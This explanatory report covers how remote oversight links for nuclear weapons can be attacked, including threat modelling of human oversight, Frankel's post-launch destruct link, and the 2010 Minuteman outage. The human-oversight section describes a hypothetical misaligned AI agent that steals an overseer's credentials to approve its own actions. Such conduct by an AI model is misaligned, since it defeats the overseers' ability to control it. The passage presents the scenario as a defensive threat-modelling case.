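# Networked oversight of weapons and the risk that advanced AI could compromise it

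## What oversight links do and why they can be attacked

An oversight link is a connection that lets someone at a distance observe, authorize, stop or direct a weapon or command system. For example, radars send data to distant command posts, and a submarine crew at sea needs a code from outside before it can launch its missiles. Governments build these links so that control of their forces does not depend on the judgment of whoever is next to the weapon, and so that they can account afterwards for what those forces did. But an intruder can try to use the same links. Securing them is now a pressing matter because militaries are moving old equipment onto modern networks while AI systems are taking over more of the work of breaking into networks.

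### Nuclear command and the always/never requirement

The links with the most at stake belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that connect leaders to nuclear forces. For example, a command center in Nebraska can send an order called an emergency action message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, NC3 is meant to let the president make nuclear decisions that are "both informed and executable", even over a damaged network. NC3 grew piecemeal from the 1950s on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems, and a forecast that sustaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

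NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. These demands conflict. A missile crew that needed no launch code could obey a genuine order faster, but it could also start a nuclear war by itself. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma.

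The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, gives limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. The chance may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident, such as a plane crash. These limits do not cover a person who obtains the right signals and sends them. The department handles that danger separately, with codes, locks and procedures that it calls use control.

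Making weapons more dependable for authorized launch tends to make accidental or unauthorized launch more likely, and vice versa. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that weapons kept ready for immediate launch are more likely to go off inadvertently, while an enemy is more likely to destroy or deactivate weapons that are heavily safeguarded and kept separate from nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Oversight links involve the same tradeoff. Requiring an outside code makes unauthorized launch harder, but it also lets an adversary who can block the code prevent an authorized launch.

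### Four kinds of link

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, another chapter of the handbook, divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. These categories are less useful for judging security, because force direction alone covers executing, terminating and disabling weapons. Classifying links by what they permit better shows what an intruder could do. The handbook gives a nuclear example of each kind of link.

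| Kind of link | What it permits | Example | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Seeing the state of a weapon or of the world around it | Radars and infrared satellites that report missile launches | Knowledge of what the owner sees, and perhaps a way to falsify it |
| Authorizing | Releasing a weapon that would otherwise stay locked | The launch code that missile and submarine crews must receive from outside | Power to block a genuine release or, at worst, to forge one |
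| Stopping | Halting or disabling a weapon or an operation | An order that terminates nuclear operations | Power to disarm the owner |
| Directing | Choosing what a weapon does and when | A command aircraft that can launch land-based missiles as a backup to their own control centers | Use of the weapon |

One platform often does several of these jobs. For example, the aircraft that can launch land-based missiles also relays the president's orders to submarines. Stopping links can be dangerous in a nuclear force, even though the worst they can do seems to be to make nothing happen. An enemy who could send a stop command could keep weapons from working when ordered, which would defeat the "always" half of the requirement. The Department of Defense describes one stop control, the command disablement system, which makes a warhead inoperable without an explosion. A human has to start it, and only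 some weapons have it. Permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming without authorization, are authorizing controls.

Each link adds to a system's attack surface. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines this as every point on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. If a guard opens a gate from another building, for example, the gate's attack surface includes the keypad, the radio receiver, the laptop that a technician plugs in for repairs, and the guard, whom a caller might talk into pressing the button.

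An attacker who gains access to a link that only reports on a weapon may learn where the weapon is, whether it works and what its owner knows. Engineers can limit the exposure to information by making the link one-way, so that data can leave the protected system but nothing can enter. A link that carries commands cannot be protected this way, because something at the weapon's end must receive a signal and act on it. An attacker might therefore use the link to control the weapon. Codes and encryption reduce the number of people who can send a valid command, but the receiver remains a possible way in.

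An intruder who cannot command a weapon may still be able to mislead the person who does. Early warning is the extreme case, because an intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, and a president would have almost no time to check sensor reports before acting on them. The Department of Defense therefore looks for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, and staff confirm what the automated displays show by talking to the sensor sites. This is a good defense against one false report, provided the sources really are independent.

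Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data and slow a government's reactions. They add that leaders might interpret an AI-enabled intrusion into a supporting system as the start of an attack, and might blame the wrong country. They describe no incident of this kind, but close calls have happened without any intruder. Lindsay points to the computer glitches, radar faults and human mistakes that nuclear safety experts have cataloged, and takes them as a sign of what deliberate interference could do.

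### The argument and the counterclaim

Overseeing weapons from a distance requires a communications link, which an intruder can reach. AI agents make this easier, so adding oversight can also add risk. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. For instance, an agent given a program that crashes will read the code, run it, change a line and run it again until the crash goes away.

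Overseeing a weapon from a distance requires a link almost by definition. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that someone who can only observe a risk cannot reduce it. The person overseeing a factory robot, for example, might need a working stop button. Effective oversight therefore requires a way to intervene, and at a distance this means a link that carries commands, which exposes control of the weapon to attack.

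Whether an intruder can reach the link depends on how far its owner isolates it. The strictest isolation is an air gap, which means that the protected system has no network connection to outside networks. For example, a computer is air-gapped if it receives new data only when an engineer carries in a disk. The term still needs careful definition. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a group that writes security rules for web certificates, Josefowitz (2022) quotes a standard definition under which the two systems have no physical connection and people move any data by hand. A colleague had suggested adding the words "or wirelessly".

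The Department of Defense says older NC3 equipment had little exposure to cyberattack because it was isolated from the global internet. The department expects the risk to grow quickly as systems move to internet protocols. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* says the same shift from analog to digital equipment could make NC3 faster and more resilient, but also brings "unprecedented vulnerabilities".

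An attacker who reaches a link is still far from controlling the systems behind it. Lindsay wrote in 2019 that the difficulty of getting remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". He explained that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target and extensive intelligence beforehand. AI agents make the engineering easier, as tests on simulated networks in 2026 have begun to show. They presumably help less with the intelligence, since a network that no outsider has seen is as unfamiliar to a model as to a person.

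Removing oversight links carries a risk that deserves equal weight, because intrusion and misuse stay hidden in a system that nobody monitors. Cutting a link closes one way in, but it may also remove the owner's best chance of noticing someone who came in another way. People still carry disks into air-gapped rooms, and some people with access are dishonest. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists insider attacks among the problems of isolated systems. It also notes that administrators must install every update by hand, so the software falls out of date if they grow lax. Although Lindsay is concerned about a larger attack surface, he credits monitoring and auditing with letting operators detect and correct faulty data. He also thinks that good network monitoring can shift the advantage toward the defender when the target is complex and valuable.

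Official advice tends to recommend monitoring connections as well as limiting them. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners including the FBI issued *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for operators of industrial machinery. It lists remote monitoring as a benefit of connection but also says that connection introduces risks. Two of its principles are to log and monitor all connectivity and to prepare a plan for isolating systems in a crisis, according to *secure connectivity principles for operational technology*, a summary by the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. The Congressional Research Service notes that US law requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack.

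Some oversight needs no network. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a US nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorized act. This check has no remote attack surface, but people in a bunker still need a communications line to report anything to a president.

Both claims can be true of the same link, so the dispute is about which links are worth having. The argument for worry is weakest for a one-way reporting link, which reduces the owner's secrecy somewhat but gives an intruder no way in, and strongest for a remote launch or stop control whose traffic nobody checks.

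### Human oversight as an attack surface

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and academic co-authors, argues more generally that human supervision of an AI system creates a new attack surface. It covers settings such as medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure, where rules like the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk AI. Earlier research had mostly examined whether such supervision works, while Ditz and colleagues examine how someone might attack it. Their analysis is conceptual; they modeled an abstract oversight system and did not attack a real one.

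Ditz and colleagues start from an account of effective oversight by Sterz and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the newer paper. On that account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. Ditz and colleagues treat each condition as an asset that an attacker could damage.

- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system, its risks and the effects of intervening. This knowledge need not be perfect. An attacker who secretly alters the AI system makes it wrong, and one who disables the overseer's support software leaves less of it.
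- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button gives none. Where the overseers work at a distance from the AI system, an attacker can remove their power by cutting off their network.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Boredom or fatigue can destroy this without any attacker. So can threats, and Ditz and colleagues also count stolen login credentials here, because the intruder's acts then look like the overseer's own.
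- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Bribery attacks this condition directly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) offers a modest remedy for the everyday version of the problem, which is to make the work motivating, and allows that designers may be unable to stop people who mean harm.

The causal-power case is the closest to weapons, because an overseer far from the system depends entirely on the connection. The other conditions also matter for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. If Ditz and colleagues are right, a government also has to defend that human and everything he or she relies on to understand the situation.

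Ditz and colleagues use threat modeling, a standard procedure in computer security for examining a system from an attacker's side. The analyst first sets the scope by drawing how data flows, marking where it enters and leaves, identifying the boundaries at which one party has more rights than another, and listing what needs protection. The analyst then searches for threats, for which Ditz and colleagues use a checklist called STRIDE. It covers spoofing (acting under a false identity), tampering, repudiation (forbidden acts that may leave no trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst then chooses countermeasures and finally reviews the work for gaps.

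In their abstract model, the overseers are the busiest point. They exchange data with the AI system, their own software and their superiors, and they receive reports from users and guidelines from an outside board. They also have more rights than the AI system because they must be able to intervene in it, which makes their credentials worth stealing. Besides human attackers, Ditz and colleagues consider a misaligned AI agent, one pursuing goals its users did not intend, that obtains an overseer's credentials and approves its own actions. They leave open how easy these attacks would be and how much damage they would do, and urge practitioners to estimate both for their own systems.

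Their countermeasures are mostly familiar: encryption, controls on network traffic, openness about a system's components, staff training, and hired teams that simulate attackers. They first list an intrusion detection system, which adds more monitoring, with sensors and a database that also need protection. They also anticipate "amplified oversight", in which AI reduces a complex situation to something a human overseer can handle, and expect that attackers may target that too.

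## The proposal to destroy missiles after an unauthorized launch

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile once it leaves its silo or submarine, but a radio "destruct link" would let its owner destroy it after launch. Test missiles have long carried such links. US commanders kept them off missiles with nuclear warheads because they feared that an enemy would learn to use the links. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel tried to answer that fear point by point, and his proposal shows what it might take to secure a remote stop control on a nuclear weapon.

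### Locks before launch

The United States put its effort into controls that act before launch. An early memorandum for the RAND Corporation research institute, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that would keep a weapon from firing without authorization.

These coded locks became known as permissive action links. The physicist Richard Garwin dates them to 1962. Garwin (1997) explains in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* that the code goes into the warhead separately from firing the missile or dropping the bomb. A rebellious officer might therefore launch a missile without causing a nuclear explosion.

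The locks spread slowly. According to Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the US arsenal had already grown to 20,000 weapons when the first locks went onto those kept overseas. Thousands of weapons on naval vessels still had no locks when he wrote, and the Navy relied on human procedures alone.

Locks on missiles also do little to prevent an unauthorized launch if the crews know the code. The online essay *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the land-based Minuteman missile, who recalled that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set the Minuteman locks to all zeros. He wrote that in the early to mid-1970s, his crew had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had dialed in any digit other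 than zero. Blair believed that SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about a safeguard interfering with a wartime order. The Air Force later removed the unlock code from the launch centers, so that crews could get it only as part of a launch order.

A warhead's lock no longer protects against misuse once someone has opened it. War on the Rocks describes US controls as focused on the time before the president authorizes use. If a missile is launched by mistake with its warhead unlocked, or if it never had a lock, the owner needs some way to destroy it in flight.

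### The Strategic Air Command's objection

Engineers knew how to destroy a missile in flight because they did it at test ranges. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, notes that the United States and Russia generally equip test missiles to break apart on a radioed order if they go off course. Frankel mentions that a range safety officer destroyed the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger after the shuttle exploded, and that another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on its third test.

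SAC refused to put the same mechanism on operational missiles because, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes Schlosser on this point. It also quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, as warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. Power may originally have been talking about locks. If so, his remark suggests that the command was wary of any device that could keep a missile from working, before or after launch.

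The objection is serious because destruct links on every operational missile would expose the whole force, and a method that worked against one missile might work against all. A link on a test missile exposes only that missile, which carries no live warhead, for a few minutes on a day its owner chose. If an adversary used such a method against the whole force, the country's missiles would fail when it needed them, violating the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Karas reports the same worry among the military in general, that an adversary could break the codes.

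### Frankel's case for a destruct link

Frankel, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already promised, in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, to try to prevent damage from an unauthorized launch. Each government agreed to notify the other of any unauthorized or accidental incident that might lead to a detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owned the weapon would also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". A government cannot keep this promise after a mistaken launch if it has no way to disarm or destroy the missile in flight.

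To find out whether anyone in Washington had studied the problem, he searched the archives of the Air Force and several defense contractors and asked former officials, including the defense secretaries Robert McNamara and Harold Brown. He found no official study of controls after launch.

The agreement gives Frankel less support than he suggests. Karas, who reprints its text, says only that destruct mechanisms would be consistent with it. Its first article commits each side to improving its safeguards "as it deems necessary", which seems to leave the choice of equipment to that side. Frankel also thought that an unauthorized launch during the Cold War might have been about as likely as an authorized one, though he didn't estimate either probability. He argued that governments had nevertheless spent almost nothing on undoing one.

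Frankel's system would detect a launch, report it to a control center, and let someone there decide whether to send the destruct code. The center would also notify the country in the missile's path. Whoever has the authority to order a launch would also have the authority to destroy the missile, since only they can say which launches are unauthorized. At the highest level, this authority lay with the president and the National Command Authorities, the officials who can order nuclear use.

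Frankel proposed that at lower levels of command with no authority to decide on a launch, different people should operate the launch equipment and the destruct link. Frankel also proposed that a president who delegates the power to launch should delegate the power to destroy to the same level. Otherwise, a commander could legitimately fire a missile that someone else had the power to destroy.

Frankel hoped that this arrangement might suit the Navy, where locks had met strong resistance. The retired submarine commanders he spoke to firmly opposed locks and were also uncomfortable with destruct links, which they expected to make weapons more complicated and less reliable. When he made them choose, they leaned toward the destruct link. Unlike a lock, it can't prevent a captain from firing, but it lets someone else destroy the missile after launch. Frankel conceded that locks would be much cheaper.

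### The odds of guessing the code

The destruct code in Frankel's design is a random number. The missile holds an identical number and compares the two. Since each code is random, an enemy who overhears one learns nothing about the next.

An enemy might try to guess. Frankel's example is a code of 32 bits, each of them a 0 or a 1, which allows

2^32 = 4,294,967,296 different codes.

The designer also limits how many attempts the missile will accept. If an enemy gets *n* different guesses at one of *N* equally likely codes, the chance of success is *n*/*N*. For 100 guesses this is

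100 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.000000023,

or about one chance in 43 million. Frankel himself said only that it would be much less than one in a million.

If 1,000 missiles each had their own code and each allowed 100 guesses, an enemy would have about one chance in 43,000 of destroying even one of them. A longer code takes little extra effort and makes guessing even harder. With 64 bits, 100 guesses would have about one chance in 184 quadrillion of succeeding. The limit on guesses is essential because without it, an enemy with enough time could try every code. Giving each missile a different code also matters. If all 1,000 shared one, an enemy could spread 100,000 different guesses across them. The chance of a correct guess would still be about one in 43,000, but it would reveal the code for every missile.

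Frankel wanted the owner to change the codes regularly, in case a spy had copied the old ones. This meant sending new codes between the missile and the control center, where someone might be listening. His solution was a one-time pad, a random key held at both ends. In his six-bit example, the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender writes a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ, which gives 010011. An eavesdropper sees only this third number, which looks as random as the other two. The receiver compares it with the key by the same rule and gets back 011010.

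The arithmetic is sound, but anyone who copies the key at either end can read the new code.

### Espionage and codes in one place

Frankel therefore worried more about spies stealing the destruct codes than about anyone guessing them. He was more concerned about theft from headquarters than from missile fields. Guards and procedures at the fields already protect launch codes, and a spy at one field could get destruct codes for only a small part of the force. Buildings higher in the chain of command may be more secure, but each would hold codes for more missiles, so one theft could expose much of the arsenal.

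The United States already accepts a risk like this with its launch codes, because the president must have them at hand even if an attack has destroyed everything else. Frankel argued that destruct codes could be dispersed more widely, because their owner would most likely need them after an accident, with no all-out attack under way and communications still working. He proposed dividing them into groups and storing each group at a separate hardened site, so that a thief at one site could not get them all.

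Frankel also proposed splitting each code into pieces kept in different places. If every piece were needed, losing one would make the rest useless, so he would let some of the pieces, say any three out of five, rebuild the whole. The owner could then lose two sites and still stop a missile, while a spy would have to get into three. If each site had a 1% chance of containing a spy, independently of the others, the chance that spies could rebuild the code would be about one in 100,000. But real sites usually have something in common. A technician who services all five, or a program that runs at all five, could bring the risk back up toward 1%.

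Frankel admitted that no principle guarantees the absence of spies. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore proposed a second code, the disable code, which would turn off the destruct link so that nobody could turn it back on remotely. The link would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis, when he expected the danger of an unauthorized launch to be highest. After an irreversible decision to launch, the control center could send the disable code. The missile would then ignore even a genuine destruct order, so an enemy who had stolen every destruct code could not use them. Frankel concluded that there was no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting destruct links on security grounds.

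The disable code, which switches off a missile's destruct link, is also sent remotely and needs as much protection as the destruct command. An insider who stole it could fire a missile and switch off the link, leaving the president with no way to stop it. Frankel suggested keeping disable codes high in the chain of command, even when launch codes go lower. This helps against a rogue officer in the field, but it puts important codes in one place again.

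In a nuclear war, the disable order might also have to reach hundreds of missiles over damaged communications, and a stolen destruct code could still destroy any missile that did not receive it. Frankel would let the control center send the disable order before the launch order if leaders had already committed to attack at a later hour. Between the two orders, though, the owner could no longer stop a missile launched by mistake.

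The figure of one in 43 million has similar limits. It holds if the missile counts guesses correctly, the codes are random, and nobody who builds or maintains the equipment works for the enemy. SAC feared that the Soviets would find some way in, and the Soviets were unlikely to rely on guessing. Dispersed codes and a disable code partly address this fear by making theft harder and less useful, but they do not justify telling a president that there is no risk.

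### Twenty more minutes

Frankel thought a destruct link could also help leaders who had launched deliberately but on bad information. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when it detects an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. Leaders have only a few minutes to decide whether the warning is real. With a destruct link, they could launch and keep checking while their missiles were in flight, which Frankel said would give them about 20 more minutes. He expected this to make the threat of launch on warning more believable, and so a better deterrent.

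Allen and Levin give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flares. They argue that if the Soviet Union had retaliated, Petrov's superiors would have realized their mistake within minutes but would have had no way to correct it.

Leaders might be more willing to order a launch if they could destroy the missiles afterward. Frankel raised the possibility that a president might "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested it. That history is weak evidence, because no US president in those years had nuclear missiles that could be destroyed after launch.

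Such a gamble would also depend on the link working for every missile launched. A link that worked 99 times out of 100 would very probably stop a single stray missile. But if failures were independent, a president who launched 100 missiles and then changed his mind would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all.

Karas was more skeptical about the time gained, writing that commanders would win "only a few minutes", partly because the other side might see the launch and fire its own missiles on warning. Proof that the first missiles had been destroyed could then come too late for the other side to destroy the ones it had fired. Frankel counted the minutes until a missile arrives, whereas for Karas the useful time could end when the other side decides to shoot back.

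Frankel had foreseen part of this problem. He wanted the owner to tell the target country about an unauthorized launch immediately, and to give it the missile's position and path so that it could see for itself that the missile was destroyed. That might work for one missile in peacetime. But a government seems unlikely to wait if it sees a hundred missiles approaching and their owner says it is still deciding what to do.

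Launch on warning also removes Frankel's best protection against spies, the code that disables the destruct link. He would withhold that code because leaders need the link to stay on while they check the warning. If the attack turned out to be real, the attacker would have had the same 20 minutes to use any destruct codes it had stolen. The case for a destruct link is therefore much stronger for a single accidental launch than for a large deliberate one.

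### Later proposals

Garwin supported controls after launch, and in 1997 he urged the United States to pay for them on Russian missiles while installing them on its own. He also described a version for submarines that needs no radio link to the missile. The missile would destroy itself after launch unless command authorities had sent an authorization code, which might be valid for only a few minutes. Equipment agreed on by both countries would alert Russia when such a code was sent. An enemy could not forge a signal to the missile in flight, but could still try to block the authorization on its way to the submarine. The owner would also lose the chance to change its mind after an authorized launch, which Frankel's 20 minutes were meant to provide.

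Sam Nunn, a former US senator, took up the idea in 2001 as an alternative to missile defense. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2001) reported his proposal that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices, so that a government could destroy a missile launched by, for instance, a renegade colonel. Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense* reported that he called this the shortest and cheapest route to missile defense and noted that test missiles already had such devices. Karas had been less sure about the price, because every missile would need the mechanism and its owner would also have to build a communications network to carry the order. He thought this would be especially hard to justify for Russian missiles near the end of their service lives.

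Nunn also co-founded and co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a charity that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI commissioned a RAND study of accidental and unauthorized launch, which examined ten options, including a destruct link. In NTI's *Nunn Urges Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*, Nunn asked why the United States and Russia should go on living with this risk so long after the Cold War. In *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a briefing to the National Academy of Sciences, the study's lead author, Mosher (2004), recommended starting consultations with Russia early but deploying a destruct system only after five to seven years.

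Mosher preferred sensors outside missile silos. They would detect heat, noise or movement and send the data to a monitoring center in the other country, so that each side could see that the other had not launched. He called this inexpensive and robust at a seminar summarized in the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003). Because such sensors only observe, an intruder could not use them to destroy a missile, but might falsify their data, which could be dangerous in a crisis. The sensors also could not stop a missile already in flight. Nunn (2004) also argued for acting before launch, telling a Carnegie conference that the United States and Russia should take all their nuclear weapons off hair-trigger status, meaning readiness to launch at very short notice.

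In 2024, Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the proposal for a destruct link. They wanted the Pentagon to include it in Sentinel, the program to replace the Minuteman III missile at an estimated cost of $140 billion. The United States still had no way to stop a nuclear missile after launch, which they blamed on officials greatly underestimating how well engineers could protect a destruct link. They argued that modern encryption makes a secure link practical, and that the missile's owner could set the codes immediately before launch, leaving spies little time to steal them.

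The link, which Allen and Levin describe as "monodirectional", would let the missile accept an order from outside but send nothing back. One-way links that protect a system do the opposite, letting data out and nothing in, so the lack of a return signal would not protect the missile against a false command. Allen and Levin also say they assume that nobody has tampered with the electronics in the missile and the warhead. They point to the physical safeguards at Sandia, the main domestic source of microelectronics for nuclear weapon components, and suggest improving them with newer methods of securing the chip supply chain.

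## The loss of contact with fifty Minuteman missiles in 2010

On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with fifty nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force traced the failure to a loose circuit card and found no sign of an intruder. But during the outage, the crews did not know the cause and could not tell whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles.

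### What the crews lost

The Associated Press (2010) reported that the missiles were Minuteman IIIs and made up one-ninth of the US land-based force. Five underground launch control centers shared responsibility for them. Each center normally controls ten missiles and can take over others if another center fails. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020) explains that the missiles must constantly report their condition to these centers. That night the crews saw only that all fifty were "down".

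VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong* reconstructs the night from Air Force records and phone transcripts published by a group that campaigns for openness about nuclear weapons. Shortly before 2 a.m., a lieutenant called a support center to say he had no idea what was happening, then broke off the call when another officer started shouting orders. An officer later woke a colonel, assured him that nothing had launched and nobody was dead, and then explained that "Nobody could see nothing."

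The crews used the failed link to monitor the missiles, send them orders and halt any launch that someone else had started. Scully reports in *Probe Into ICBM Glitch To Take Months*, a National Journal article, that the alarms for intruders and for a warhead separating from its missile also went offline. The Air Force told the Associated Press that it could still monitor the missiles' security. Both accounts may be right, because security cameras kept working and showed that no missile had left its silo.

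Accounts differ slightly on how long the loss of contact lasted. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, a story from the Pentagon's news service, gives nearly 45 minutes, while NTI's *Air Force Loses Contact with missiles at Wyoming base* quotes a spokesman as saying "almost an hour". The difference may depend on when each account considers the incident over. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They then put all fifty missiles under one control center and brought the other centers back online, except for one that stayed offline for study.

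The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who recalled the all-zero codes, later wrote that the crews could not have fired them on a president's order. Both statements can be true, because a command aircraft could still have launched the missiles, as Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) noted, quoting The Atlantic.

The aircraft preserved the "always" half of the always/never requirement, but the "never" half was weaker than usual. Crews on the ground can normally block a launch command from the air, and Borja points out that they lost this ability when they lost the ability to monitor the missiles. An unauthorized launch would still have required codes that the crews do not have, and the Air Force said there was never any danger of one.

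### A loose circuit card

The first press reports attributed the loss of contact to a power failure, but the Air Force denied this. The five control centers take turns transmitting over a shared line. Three days after the event, a spokesman told Cronk that one center "didn't wait to take its turn". Its transmission jammed the line for all five.

In November Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who commanded the nuclear missiles and bombers, said that equipment in one of the control centers had probably malfunctioned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*. *Warren Mishap No Bar To START* (2010), a report of a press breakfast with Klotz, puts the malfunction in a silo. The Air Force's engineering analysis supports the control center account. A maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card in a control center's computer about ten hours before the loss of contact.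 Either the worker had not pushed the card all the way in or vibration had shaken it loose, and VICE News reports that this left a gap of one-sixteenth of an inch.

The card was a single point of failure, meaning that its failure affected the whole system. The squadron had five control centers so that it could keep operating if it lost one. But all five shared a line, so a center that transmitted out of turn did more harm than one that stopped transmitting.

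The Air Force had already briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron twice, in June and August 1998. Investigators traced the trouble to a different loose card in the same type of computer, and recommended changing how workers installed the cards and looking into new hardware. The official report on the 2010 event, which Borja quotes, concluded that the Air Force had never carried out some of these recommendations, and that doing so might have prevented the failure or made it shorter and less severe. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software, hardware to hold the cards in place, and equipment to detect jamming on the line.

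### Telling a fault from an attack

The crews had a checklist for this kind of failure, but they could not tell from their screens whether the cause was a fault or an attack. According to VICE News, they might have feared a renegade crew, someone splicing into the cables, or a hacker. Cameras could show that the missiles were still in the ground, but not whether one of them had received a false command.

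Contact with the missiles returned long before anyone could be confident about why it had failed. The crews isolated the faulty center within the hour, and security forces took several hours to inspect all fifty sites. By the third day the Air Force could say that it had no indication of a malicious cause. Two days later, General Carrol Chandler, its second-ranking officer, still would not rule out examining external causes in the review of the failure. Scully reported that the review would take months.

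No public account describes an intrusion. The event shows how much confusion losing this link can cause, regardless of why it is lost, but it is not evidence that an outsider could have reached the link.

People at the time disagreed about how serious the failure was, partly because the Senate was about to consider New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it "one of the most serious and sizable ruptures" in the history of nuclear command and control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* replied that the failure had never affected national security, since it involved only about 3% of the country's warheads. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, saw "a very serious reliability issue". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him saying that he had seen a single missile drop out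 three or four times in 300 day-long shifts.

The federation makes the stronger argument about deterrence, because no enemy could have counted on escaping retaliation. But Noonan's concern is the equipment, and the two failures in 1998 support it.

### The cyber review and Blair's account

President Obama ordered a separate investigation into whether someone could hack into the nuclear arsenal and launch an attack. It produced an 88-page report, code-named "Red Domino", in December 2011. The report was still classified when Borja wrote about it, so the public has had to rely on conflicting accounts of the investigation.

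The most alarming account is Blair's (2017) New York Times opinion article *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, reprinted by Gulf News. He wrote that Obama was not satisfied with the explanation about the circuit card and told investigators to look for similar weaknesses. According to officials involved, they found some. One was that internet connections at the silos could have let hackers disable missiles for days or weeks. Blair did not describe this as a way to launch missiles, and he wrote that the government had since fixed the problem.

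Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote Red Domino, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Morris spoke on the record about work he had done himself, while Blair relied on unnamed officials. But Morris was defending his own report, and he and Blair may have been describing different work. VICE News presents Blair's claim as an account of Red Domino, but Blair's article never mentions it. VICE News also describes the missile system as completely air-gapped, which is hard to reconcile with internet connections at the silos.

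Blair also wrote, again citing interviews with military officials, that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a weakness that could have let outsiders take control of a naval transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. By his account, the Navy changed its procedures so that crews had to confirm an unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it.

### Principles of secure operation

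Borja judges the missile force by six principles from computer security and dependable computing, a related field that also covers accidents and honest mistakes. Most of her evidence is about physical safeguards and operating procedures, because details of the computers are secret. She warns that good physical security does not prove the computers are secure.

| Principle | Meaning | Example from the missile force |
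|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorized people can see the data | Details of how vulnerable the missiles are to cyberattack are classified |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter the system or its data without authority, even by accident | Arming, targeting and launching a missile take many separate codes |
| Availability | The system responds promptly to authorized users | A president's order can travel by telephone, satellite or radio |
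| Reliability | The system does its job correctly | Crews run simulated launches that stop just before ignition |
| Safety | The system does no harm, even when someone makes a mistake | The missiles' default targets are in the ocean |
| Maintainability | People can repair and update the system | The Air Force plans maintenance weeks or months ahead |

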